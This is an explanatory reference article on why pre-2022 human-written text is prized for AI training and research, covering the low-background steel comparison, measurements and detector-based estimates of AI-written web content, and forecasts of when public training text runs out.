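# Pre-2022 human-written text as a scarce resource for AI

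## What is pre-2022 text, and why would anyone prize it?

Pre-2022 text is writing from before generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, came into wide use. The strict cutoff is 1 January 2022. A looser one is 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Books, newspapers, web pages, forum posts and private emails all count, whatever their language or quality, provided nobody has altered them since. People wrote nearly all of it, and the stock cannot grow because anything written now, even without AI, falls after the cutoff.

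Most of the interest comes from people who build or study language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. These models learn from text, and some of the new text on the web was generated by earlier models. Linguists, historians and archivists want the older text for their own reasons.

### How a language model learns from text

Training starts from a corpus, a body of text collected for training or study. Software splits the corpus into tokens, the units a model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in stretches of text from across the corpus. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a likelier guess. Nobody labels the text as true or false, or as well or badly written. The model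 picks up grammar, facts, style and common mistakes alike, because all of them help with prediction. This is why people care about who, or what, wrote the corpus.

Training datasets are very large. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes an open dataset of about two trillion tokens, or roughly one and a half trillion words, all out of copyright or under permissive licences. A single author supplies only a tiny share of a dataset on this scale. In *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, Willison found 189,767 tokens from his own website in C4, a corpus that developers have often used for training. They made up 0.0001% of the total.

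Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given in the style of the text it was trained on. If asked a question, it may well produce four more questions, as an exam paper would. Later training stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, have people rate or correct samples of its output, and adjust it towards what the raters prefer. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues call the work with human raters a "layer of manners" on top of what the model has already learned.

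Mahari and Longpre point out in *Discit ergo est* that the curated data used to shape an assistant is far smaller than the pretraining corpus but has a disproportionately large effect, while leaving particular items out of pretraining is less likely to make a noticeable difference. Because people create the curated data specifically to train AI, its age is seldom an issue. The argument about old text is therefore mainly about pretraining and about text in bulk, since no single old newspaper article matters much to a model.

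Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that runs a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl publishes the results as snapshots, which are dated copies of a great many pages. According to Archivarix's *Browse the archive catalog*, each crawl has a free index that shows whether and when the crawler captured a given address, and anyone can then retrieve the stored page. C4 is a filtered version of this material. Filtering matters because the crawl collects a lot of text that nobody would choose to train a model on. In a report on Common Crawl, the Mozilla Foundation urged AI builders to filter out more of the problematic content and, in the long term, to rely less on such sources.

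The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive, keeps successive copies of individual pages so that a reader can look up an address and see the page as it stood on an earlier day. Swan reports in *Epochs of contamination* that the Wayback Machine's index passed a trillion pages in the autumn of 2025. Neither collection began as a defence against AI text, but both have become relevant to it because a copy made in 2019 cannot contain a sentence written in 2024.

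### Steel from before the bomb

People usually explain the appeal of old text by comparing it to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron. After the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, and the many atmospheric tests that followed, the air carried traces of radioactive material such as cobalt-60, and some of it ended up in the metal. Chemistry World's *Low-background steel* describes the result as "a little bit radioactive". This makes no difference to a bridge, but it matters in the shielding around an instrument that measures very faint radiation, because the shield adds to the reading.

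Builders of such instruments found plenty of older metal in sunken or scrapped warships. Steel from the hull of the battleship USS *Indiana* became part of a shielded room in Richland, Washington, where staff measure radioactivity inside the human body. Another source was the German fleet that Admiral Ludwig von Reuter scuttled in 1919. Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet So Badly* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher and co-author of Burden's, calling the scuttling the "greatest contribution to nuclear medicine in the world".

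*Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025) traces the comparison between steel and text to a post by the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. McDonald compared the use of pre-2022 data for future AI to the use of special steel for sensitive detectors. Pant, a former technology chief at *The New York Times*, has a stake in the matter because he advised a company that brings publishers and AI developers together. He still writes that it "remains to be seen" whether old content will become a treasured resource.

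By mid-2023 the idea was circulating widely. In *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, Rickard (2023) argued that training data untouched by AI would become harder to find, because developers train models on the internet, models generate more and more of its text, and their output is hard to detect. He added that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were already using language models to do the data labelling they were paid for.

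John Graham-Cumming, a software engineer and board member of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website based on the comparison, lowbackgroundsteel.ai, in March 2023. It catalogues text, images and video from before AI output became widespread, but it drew wide attention only after he wrote about it on 10 June 2025. Palmer's *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data* lists some of the site's entries, including a full copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and Project Gutenberg, the online library of mostly out-of-copyright books.

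Graham-Cumming describes his motives more mildly than the headlines do. On Hacker News, he wrote that he was not "allergic" to AI content and wanted "to keep track of stuff that we know humans made". He also recalled POPFile, an email filter he wrote in the early 2000s that learned to tell spam from wanted mail. Users could turn on an option that trained the filter on its own confident classifications as though a person had supplied the labels. To his surprise, this worked well and helped the filter pick up spammers' new tricks. The case shows that a machine learning from its own output does not always get worse, but it does not settle anything about language models, because sorting mail into two very distinct piles is much easier than writing prose.

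### Where the comparison breaks down

A steel plate used in one detector is not available for another, but a thousand laboratories can download the August 2022 Wikipedia without using it up. Old text can be scarce only in that no more of it will appear, or that somebody holds the sole copy and will not share it. The second kind of scarcity is a matter of ownership and law, and the comparison with steel from sunken ships does little to explain it.

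Demand for old steel also fell. At its peak in 1963, fallout added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background dose of 2.40. The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of that year ended most atmospheric testing, the radioactive material decayed, and by 2008 fallout added only 0.005. New steel is now good enough for most sensitive work. By contrast, AI-written pages on the web do not decay, and people keep publishing them, so in this respect the comparison with steel, if anything, understates the value of old text.

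Pant points out that manufacturers can make new low-background steel, and the builders of PandaX-II, a particle detector, described using some in 2016. People likewise still write without AI. If developers could be sure which new text was human-written, they would need old text much less, so much of old text's extra value comes from certainty about who wrote it.

That certainty is harder to get with text than with metal. An instrument can measure the radioactivity of a steel plate, but no similarly reliable instrument exists for prose. Pant also objects that calling text "contaminated" is a judgement that needs a stated defect, such as factual error, loss of variety or an undisclosed source. The word also causes confusion because it has two meanings, and a corpus can be contaminated in one sense but not the other. AI contamination is AI-written text mixed unlabelled into a corpus that its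 users take to be human-written. Burden and colleagues note that AI developers usually use "data contamination" to mean test leakage, the presence of evaluation questions or answers in a model's training data.

Finally, text goes out of date. A steel plate from 1919 shields as well as it ever did, but a corpus that stops in 2021 has nothing on later events, slang or software. Even a developer with a perfect store of old text would have to keep collecting new text.

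### Why 2022, and how clean is the line?

The main argument for a 2022 cutoff is the volume of machine text produced since then. Before ChatGPT, producing fluent machine text took some technical knowledge or a paid tool, but afterwards anyone with a browser could do it in seconds. Chiodo, quoted by Landymore, calls everything before the cutoff "safe, fine, clean" and everything after it "dirty", though in the same interview he makes the weaker claim that data from before 2022 has "minimal, if any" contamination from generative AI.

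A pre-2022 date is, as Pant puts it, "useful context, not an authorship certificate", because machines were already producing text by then. OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, in 2019 and the much more capable GPT-3 in 2020, and businesses were selling marketing copy from GPT-3 well before ChatGPT was released. Other kinds of machine text are older. Website owners had for years used automatic translation to fill pages in languages they did not speak. Others ran "spinning" software, which swaps words for synonyms to turn one advertisement or article into dozens of near-copies that a search engine will treat as new. In June 2015 the Associated Press described how it used software to produce corporate earnings reports.

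Machine-generated text from before 2022 matters more for some uses than for others. A trillion-token corpus with a little advertising reworded by software is still overwhelmingly human-written, and ordinary filtering removes some of the worst. A linguist who wants a sample of unaided human English from 2021 has more reason to worry, particularly about genres such as product descriptions.

Choosing between the two cutoffs involves a similar trade-off. The strict date discards eleven months of mostly human writing to exclude text from the last and busiest months of the GPT-3 tools. The August 2022 Wikipedia, one of the best-known entries in Graham-Cumming's catalogue, meets only the looser cutoff.

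The definition depends on when the text took its present form. A page that first appeared in 2015 does not qualify if its text was rewritten in 2024. Newspaper articles from 2019 still qualify if the newspaper exports them to a new file in 2025. Burden and colleagues warn that date stamps are easy to change, so a stamp by itself is weak evidence.

### Three claims about its value

People who prize old text may mean that developers need it to train good models, that it gives its holders market power, or that it is an irreplaceable scientific control. People often make these claims together, but evidence for one may not support another.

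The training claim rests on model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when models train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. Burden and colleagues argue that developers could come to need data from before 2022 because AI text is difficult to remove from a dataset. Chiodo concedes that it is "not clear to what extent model collapse will be a problem", but argues that if it proves serious, cleaning up afterwards will be "prohibitively expensive, probably impossible". This is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it doesn't show that the harm is happening.

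Rickard was undecided, despite what his title suggests. He wrote that model output might degrade later models, or might supply them with nearly endless training material of better quality than human text. He asked whether spell-checkers and grammar assistants, which had been altering human prose for years, had made the latest models any worse. He also thought human-only collections such as Reddit might lose value because they are full of mistakes and bias. Readers of Graham-Cumming's post raised further doubts. One observed that developers routinely train smaller models on the output of other models, with good results. Another expected future systems to learn from experience, for example by repairing cars instead of reading repair manuals, which would make the state of the web matter much less.

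The claim about market power requires not only that old text be useful for training, but also that newcomers be unable to get it. Anyone can download Common Crawl's old snapshots or an old copy of Wikipedia, so public archives give established companies little advantage. Burden and colleagues are concerned with private collections. Companies that ran email, messaging or grammar-checking services before 2022 hold enormous amounts of human writing that was never public, and a newcomer may be unable to buy anything equivalent. Established companies also have millions of users who rate answers for free, which would be an advantage even if the age of text did not matter.

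Competition authorities have a broader version of this worry. According to *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the US Federal Trade Commission and others have advanced the theory that a few firms with large amounts of proprietary and user data may gain an unassailable lead in generative AI. The paper disputes this theory but accepts that a growing proportion of public data is AI output, which can degrade models trained on it.

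Using old text as a control is the least commercial of the three ideas. In an experiment, the control is the group that did not receive the treatment. Anyone who wants to know how AI has changed written English needs a sample from before the change. A later sample will not do, because even people who never use a chatbot now read text that chatbots wrote. One commenter on Graham-Cumming's post gave the example of word-frequency databases, which linguists build to record how often people use each word and which AI text would skew. Linguists would still need old text even if synthetic data, which developers generate for training, turned out to be better than human writing in every respect. They need only a modest amount of old text, but they must be confident of its date.

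An example from the same discussion shows how old material can settle a question of fact. A commenter remembered that AutoSketch, an MS-DOS drawing program, had a game of Connect Four in one of its menus. Almost nobody had mentioned this online. When the commenter asked several chatbots in 2025 which program it was, they named the wrong ones, and ChatGPT gave a different wrong answer each time. The fear was that someone would publish one of these answers and later models would learn it as fact. Another reader settled the matter by downloading the old program and finding the game's instructions in its files.

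## How much of the web is now written by AI?

The case for valuing older text depends partly on how much AI text has appeared since 2022. The broadest measurement found AI-generated or AI-edited text on about 24% of web pages in August 2026, while studies of newly published English pages mostly find shares between a third and a half. Early forecasts were much higher. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in a 2022 report that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

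### The web as a whole

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They sorted websites into six tiers by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves well linked, and drew sites and then pages from every tier. They then weighted the results to match the actual mix of pages in each snapshot. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. This rule excludes login screens and bare menus, and the crawler cannot reach many of the big social media platforms, so the estimate covers longer writing on the open web.

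The estimated AI-written share for August 2026 is 23.6%. The share hardly changed before early 2023. It then rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text has spread unevenly. In August 2026, 32.8% of English-only pages contained it, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and 14.6% on .org, but only about 6% on .edu and .gov, which belong mainly to American universities and government bodies. It was 11.6% on the best-linked sites, such as Yahoo and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least-linked. The two least-linked tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon, hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021. Most of these gaps remained when the researchers compared otherwise similar pages. A developer who favours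 well-linked or official sites will therefore collect less AI text than the overall share suggests.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a free AI detector from Pangram Labs, which flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. They also counted a few habits of style that AI models favour, which requires no detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. People use em dashes too, and may be picking up the habit from chatbots, but the count moved in the same direction as the detector's results.

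### Newly published pages

A snapshot of the web mixes new pages with old ones, and the old ones lower the overall share flagged as AI-written. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the flagged share for July 2026 rose to 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and those pages are not a random selection, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*.

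Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, made up for missing publication dates by treating the date of each page's oldest copy in the Wayback Machine as its publication date. They then tested the longest paragraph on the page if it was in English and had at least 100 words. Their monthly samples run from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% of new pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

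The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and list pieces from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026, and averaged the results. AI had written most of the text in 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and in 48% within two years. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025, which Graphite suspects is because publishers found that AI-written articles did badly in search results. Marketers produce articles and list pieces in bulk, which probably explains why the share is higher here than among new web pages in general.

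Graphite's plateau is compatible with the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found. Even if the share of AI text among new pages is flat, the overall share keeps rising as long as new pages contain a larger share of AI text than existing ones.

Newspapers contain much less AI-written text. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025, drawn from 1,528 US newspapers, through Pangram's commercial detector. The detector labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined figure was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers.

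### How detectors work, and how they go wrong

All of these figures come from software that classifies a text by its wording. Pangram trained its detectors on many texts of known origin, and they learned which patterns of word choice and sentence structure go with AI. Binoculars, a free detector from academic researchers, works without labelled examples. It runs a text through a language model and measures how unlikely each token is, given the ones before it. Models tend to choose likely words, so text written by one model usually scores lower on another than human prose does. Some subjects lead to unlikely wording whoever writes about them, so Binoculars divides the score by a baseline, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are according to a closely related model. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text.

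A detector makes a false positive when it flags human text and a false negative when it misses AI text. Its sensitivity is the share of AI text that it catches. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold score for counting a text as AI, and raising that threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) cites a test in which cutting the Binoculars detector's false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI text it missed from 20% to 27%.

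Short texts are hard to classify as human or AI. When Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors on texts of ten words or fewer, Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of the human texts as AI and detected only 62% of the AI texts. On texts of more than 50 words, three of the four detectors made almost no mistakes. Binoculars also detected every AI text in a plain file, but only 89% of the same texts inside a web page's code.

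Detectors can also mistake famous human texts for AI writing. A system by He and Govindan classified a website that hosts the Bible as AI-written, because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models predict its wording easily.

### Calibration on old snapshots

To measure how often a detector mistakenly flags human writing, researchers need text that is certainly human-written and resembles the text they want to study. Testing on tidy essays can give a misleading rate. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard English test collection. The same setting flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A researcher who assumed the 1% rate held for web pages would have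 counted several percentage points of false alarms as AI text.

Pre-2022 snapshots solve this problem because they come from the same crawler and similar websites as the recent ones, and almost none of their text can have come from a modern chatbot. Nearly everything a detector flags in them is a false alarm, so the flagged share is its false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots this way and calculated separate rates for different languages, page lengths, domain types and tiers of site.

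Other researchers have done the same on a smaller scale. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before December 2022, or 0.1%. Graphite's three detectors each flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) reports that a pilot for *DeGenTWeb* wrongly flagged 16 of 1,315 sites that Common Crawl had captured only before ChatGPT's release.

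All of this assumes that people wrote the old pages. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, whereas Open Pangram had flagged 1,593. This is good evidence that Open Pangram's flags were mistakes, but it does not rule out older kinds of machine text. Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier commercial version of Pangram failed to recognise the output of two old OpenAI base models similar to GPT-3. If the old snapshots contain some GPT-3 marketing copy, the measured false-positive rate will be too high and the estimate for 2026 slightly too low.

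Freely downloadable old text serves as a control here. Researchers can't use it to measure how much AI text a detector misses, because it contains hardly any. Instead, they generate text with known models and count how much of it the detector catches. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram catches about 73% of fully AI-generated text in English and only 36% in other languages.

With both rates in hand, anyone can correct a raw count. The flagged pages are the AI pages that the detector catches plus the human pages that it flags by mistake:

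flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 26% of pages, catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. The true share of AI text is then (0.26 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 27%. The correction is small here because the missed AI pages and the wrongly flagged human pages largely cancel out. Visokay and colleagues apply the same logic in a larger statistical model, which combines two detectors and includes the uncertainty about their error rates in the final estimate.

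### Why the figures differ

The studies count different things, and most of them report what a detector flagged without correcting for its mistakes.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Share | What the share means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for error |
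| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% | Signs of AI writing or editing, raw flags |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Signs of AI writing or editing, raw flags |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Wayback Machine | Mid-2025 | 35% | AI-generated or AI-assisted, raw flags |
| Graphite | New English articles and list pieces | Early 2026 | 50% | Mostly AI-generated, average of three detectors |
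| Russell and colleagues | New articles in US newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9% | Wholly or partly AI-generated, raw flags |
| He and Govindan | Websites that first appear in their sample in 2026 | January to July 2026 | 21% | Sites whose prose is mostly AI-generated, a lower bound |

Much of the spread between estimates comes from the age of the pages and how each study treats editing. Visokay and colleagues count a page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished as AI text, while the system from He and Govindan is designed to leave such pages out.

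The gap between the two studies of the web as a whole is the hardest to explain. Both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl snapshots from the summer of 2026, but Pew found AI text on 10% of English pages and the other study found it on 33% of English-only pages. Correcting for the detector's 1% false-positive rate and 73% sensitivity raises Pew's figure only to about 13%.

The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of pages if they had included every English page, without extracting the main text or discarding short pages. That is still above Pew Research Center's figure, and the rest of the difference probably comes from the cut-off score. Pew chose its cut-off to match the results of a commercial Pangram model and flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5%. A stricter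 cut-off also misses more AI text. The higher estimate is more useful for questions about training data, because developers also strip out menus and discard very short pages.

Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on Pangram's detector. The company also gave two of the teams free use of the detector or a research grant, and some of its staff co-wrote the newspaper study. The best outside check comes from He and Govindan, who used a different kind of detector, Binoculars. They classified 25% of the sites that first appeared in their sample in the first half of 2025 as mostly AI-written, up from 2% in late 2022. Their figures are not directly comparable with the others because they counted whole sites, but the rise is of a similar size.

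### What a good estimate cannot do for a single page

In the worked example, a sample of 10,000 pages would contain about 2,730 with AI text. The detector would catch 2,455 of them and wrongly flag 145 human pages, for a total of 2,600 flags. It would miss about 270 AI pages. Someone who kept only the 7,400 unflagged pages would still have AI text on roughly one page in 27, and couldn't tell which pages those were. The correction works for the total because mistakes in opposite directions offset each other, but it can't show whether a particular page was misclassified.

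A detector's flag isn't conclusive either, particularly where AI text is rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are mostly AI-written and a detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if the detector caught every mostly AI-written site, about a sixth of the sites it flagged would be human-written.

A page's label can also change with the version of the software. Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and a commercial Pangram model. The two flagged similar numbers of pages but disagreed on 4% of them all, which is a lot when only about a tenth of pages are flagged.

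Such disagreements matter when a reputation is at stake. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

Many pages can't be classed simply as human or AI, because people and AI now write many articles together, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Russell and colleagues describe a newspaper article that their detector classed as human although it contained an AI-generated quotation, which somebody had probably sent to the reporter. They also found a journalist who appeared to have republished human-written stories from 2021 in new, AI-assisted versions. A reliable date for the exact wording would settle such a case better than any detector, though proving a date can also be difficult.

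### If the error rates have changed since 2022

Testing a detector on web snapshots from 2019 to 2021 gives its false-positive rate for that period. The rate may be different now, because website templates change and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. The detector's sensitivity can also change, because each new model writes a little differently from the ones used to test the detector.

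In the worked example, the detector flags 26% of pages. With a 2% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity, that means AI wrote 27% of pages. If the detector still flags 26% but its false-positive rate has risen to 10%, the true share is 20%. If only its sensitivity has changed, falling to 60%, the true share is 41%.

There is direct evidence that free detectors, at least, have become less sensitive to AI-written text. In April 2025 He and Govindan made 45 websites with an AI tool from the company Wix, and their Binoculars-based system recognised almost all of them. After Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, the system missed all 67 new sites they made with it, as well as every site they generated with several of the year's leading models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In their Common Crawl data, the share of new sites that were mostly AI-written appeared to fall from 25%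 in early 2025 to 21% in early 2026. They suspect that the system was missing text from newer models, and treat their figures as lower bounds. Pangram's commercial detector recognised the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

Visokay and colleagues tried to allow for such changes by letting each detector's error rates shift once after 2021. Assuming no shift raised the estimate for August 2026 from 23.6% to 27.7%, but made the model fit the data much worse. Fifteen versions of the model that allowed a single shift and a trend over time, including the main one, gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%.

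The researchers got a less reassuring result on a smaller sample when they let the false-positive rate drift gradually from one snapshot to the next. The model then attributed much of the recent rise in flags to a worsening detector, and its estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. This version fitted the data about as well as the one with a single shift, so flags alone can't show how much of the rise comes from AI text and how much from false positives.

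The low end of that range is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. In Pew's comparison, the commercial Pangram model flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT and still showed a clear rise afterwards. But the 24% estimate is less certain than its published margin of error (22.9% to 24.4%) implies, because that margin assumes the error rates changed only once. To resolve this, researchers would need a large sample of recent web pages that people demonstrably wrote without AI, which is much harder to get than a 2019 snapshot.

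## Is human-written text running out?

Human-written text may be scarce because people have written a limited amount of it, because its owners won't share it, or because nobody can reliably tell it from AI text. Forecasts that AI developers will run out deal only with the amount. They compare the text on the public web with the size of training datasets, which has grown quickly. So far developers have not run out. The largest disclosed training runs have used some 30 to 40 trillion tokens, while the usable stock is about 300 trillion by the best-known estimate.

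### Epoch AI's estimate

That estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks and forecasts AI development. Its first attempt, in November 2022, was gloomier. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The team rebuilt the forecast in 2024, in a revised version of the paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), *Will we run out of data?*

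They began with the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published figure is a little higher, at 510 trillion tokens, because it comes from a simulation that allows for uncertainty in each input. The 95% range is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because outsiders can only guess at the size of Google's index. As a check, the team estimated the size of the whole web from the number of internet users and how much they write. They treated the result, 3,100 trillion tokens, as an upper bound because it includes social media posts that search engines can't reach.

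Villalobos and colleagues next adjusted for quality. They judged from published filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. In one of those experiments, a model did best when trained on the top tenth of a Common Crawl sample, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth.

The last adjustment is for repetition. A developer can train a model on the same text more than once, though the model learns less from each extra pass. The team assumed that repetition could multiply a dataset's effective size by at most five. In a web summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting them three times gives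 roughly this figure.

The 300 trillion therefore includes the same text several times, and the amount of distinct usable text is probably nearer 100 trillion. *A Stargate for Data*, a 2026 essay by Will DePue, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, gives 300 trillion as the amount of useful public human text without mentioning repetition.

For the demand side, the team made two projections and gave them equal weight. One simply extended the past. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest stood at around 10 trillion tokens. The other started from computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter, the parameters being the model's adjustable internal numbers. Earlier research had found that a developer gets the most from a given amount of computing with about 20 tokens per parameter.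 If C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then:

C = 6 × N × D and D = 20 × N, so D = √(20 × C / 6)

Four times the computing power thus requires only twice the text. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the amount at which the team's projections of supply and demand meet. The median date when they meet is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

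The text would run out sooner if developers "overtrain", meaning they train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends. They do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The stock would last until 2027 at five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, but would have run out in 2025 at a hundred times. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about ten times the recommended ratio.

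### How the forecast has fared

The 2022 forecast put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, and in one sense it came true, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Developers could go past the predicted limit because by then they had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to make better training data than collections of books and papers. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this discovery raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and repeating text in training multiplied it by a further two to five. The first forecast failed because its definition of usable text went out of date within two years, and the same could happen to the second.

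If the largest datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Two datasets disclosed in 2025 were larger than this projection. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens, including images and video, for Llama 4 Scout in April, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. The Chinese company Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for *Kimi K2* (2025).

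The 2026 figures are below the trend. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training the K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens, bringing the total to about 30 trillion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the added tokens included other media as well as text. DeepSeek trained the larger version of its V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder. To use 300 trillion by 2028, developers would have to roughly triple their datasets in each of the next two years. Dates late in the forecast range now look more likely than the median.

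One weakness of this conclusion is that it relies on published figures. OpenAI and Google did not disclose dataset sizes for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, and the largest undisclosed training runs may be larger than any on record. But the disclosed totals overstate how much distinct human text was used, because they count every token the model processed, including repeats, computer code and synthetic data.

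Epoch AI has not settled the question with newer figures. Its ten most recent *Data Insights*, from September to December 2026, include several on computing power and none on the stock of text. One reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. The 2024 estimate put growth in the stock of text at 0% to 10% a year, so computing power is still growing far faster than text, even if dataset sizes have levelled off.

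### What people mean by "peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the phrase "peak data" in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He argued that computing power keeps growing but training data does not, because "we have but one internet", and compared the data to fossil fuel. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes his conclusion that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end".

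Sutskever's claim is about one stage of training. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* reports that he also named some ways forward, which were agents, synthetic data and using more computing when a model answers. The Independent's *AI has run out of training data, warns data chief* later applied the words "will unquestionably end" to AI's rapid development as a whole, a claim he had not made. Sutskever also had a stake in new methods, having left OpenAI that May to found his own company.

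Elon Musk went further in a January 2025 interview, saying that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened "basically last year" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). Taken literally, this is wrong, since much human knowledge is in private files and unscanned books. It is doubtful even for public web text, because the datasets disclosed by then held around 15 trillion tokens, a fraction of what Epoch considered usable. Musk's practical point was that developers would have to turn to synthetic data, as Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested in 2023. Asked about the supposed crisis, Villalobos said, "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies."

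Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, said "We've already run out of data" on a podcast recorded on 25 September (Goldman Sachs, 2025). The bank published it with a notice that the views might not be its own. Matt's *AI Street* newsletter reports that Raphael also said companies still hold vast amounts of valuable data, an encouraging message for a bank with decades of records.

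DePue's July 2026 version is the most careful about what has run short. He writes that developers will soon reach the limits of public data for pretraining because the web does not produce enough good new text to meet demand. He expects them to buy or commission the rest.

None of these speakers offered a new measurement of the stock of text. They mostly shared the belief that developers had already collected the free, easily available text and that further gains would have to come from something else. This can be true even if much of the stock remains unused.

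### A current training run and the pre-2022 web

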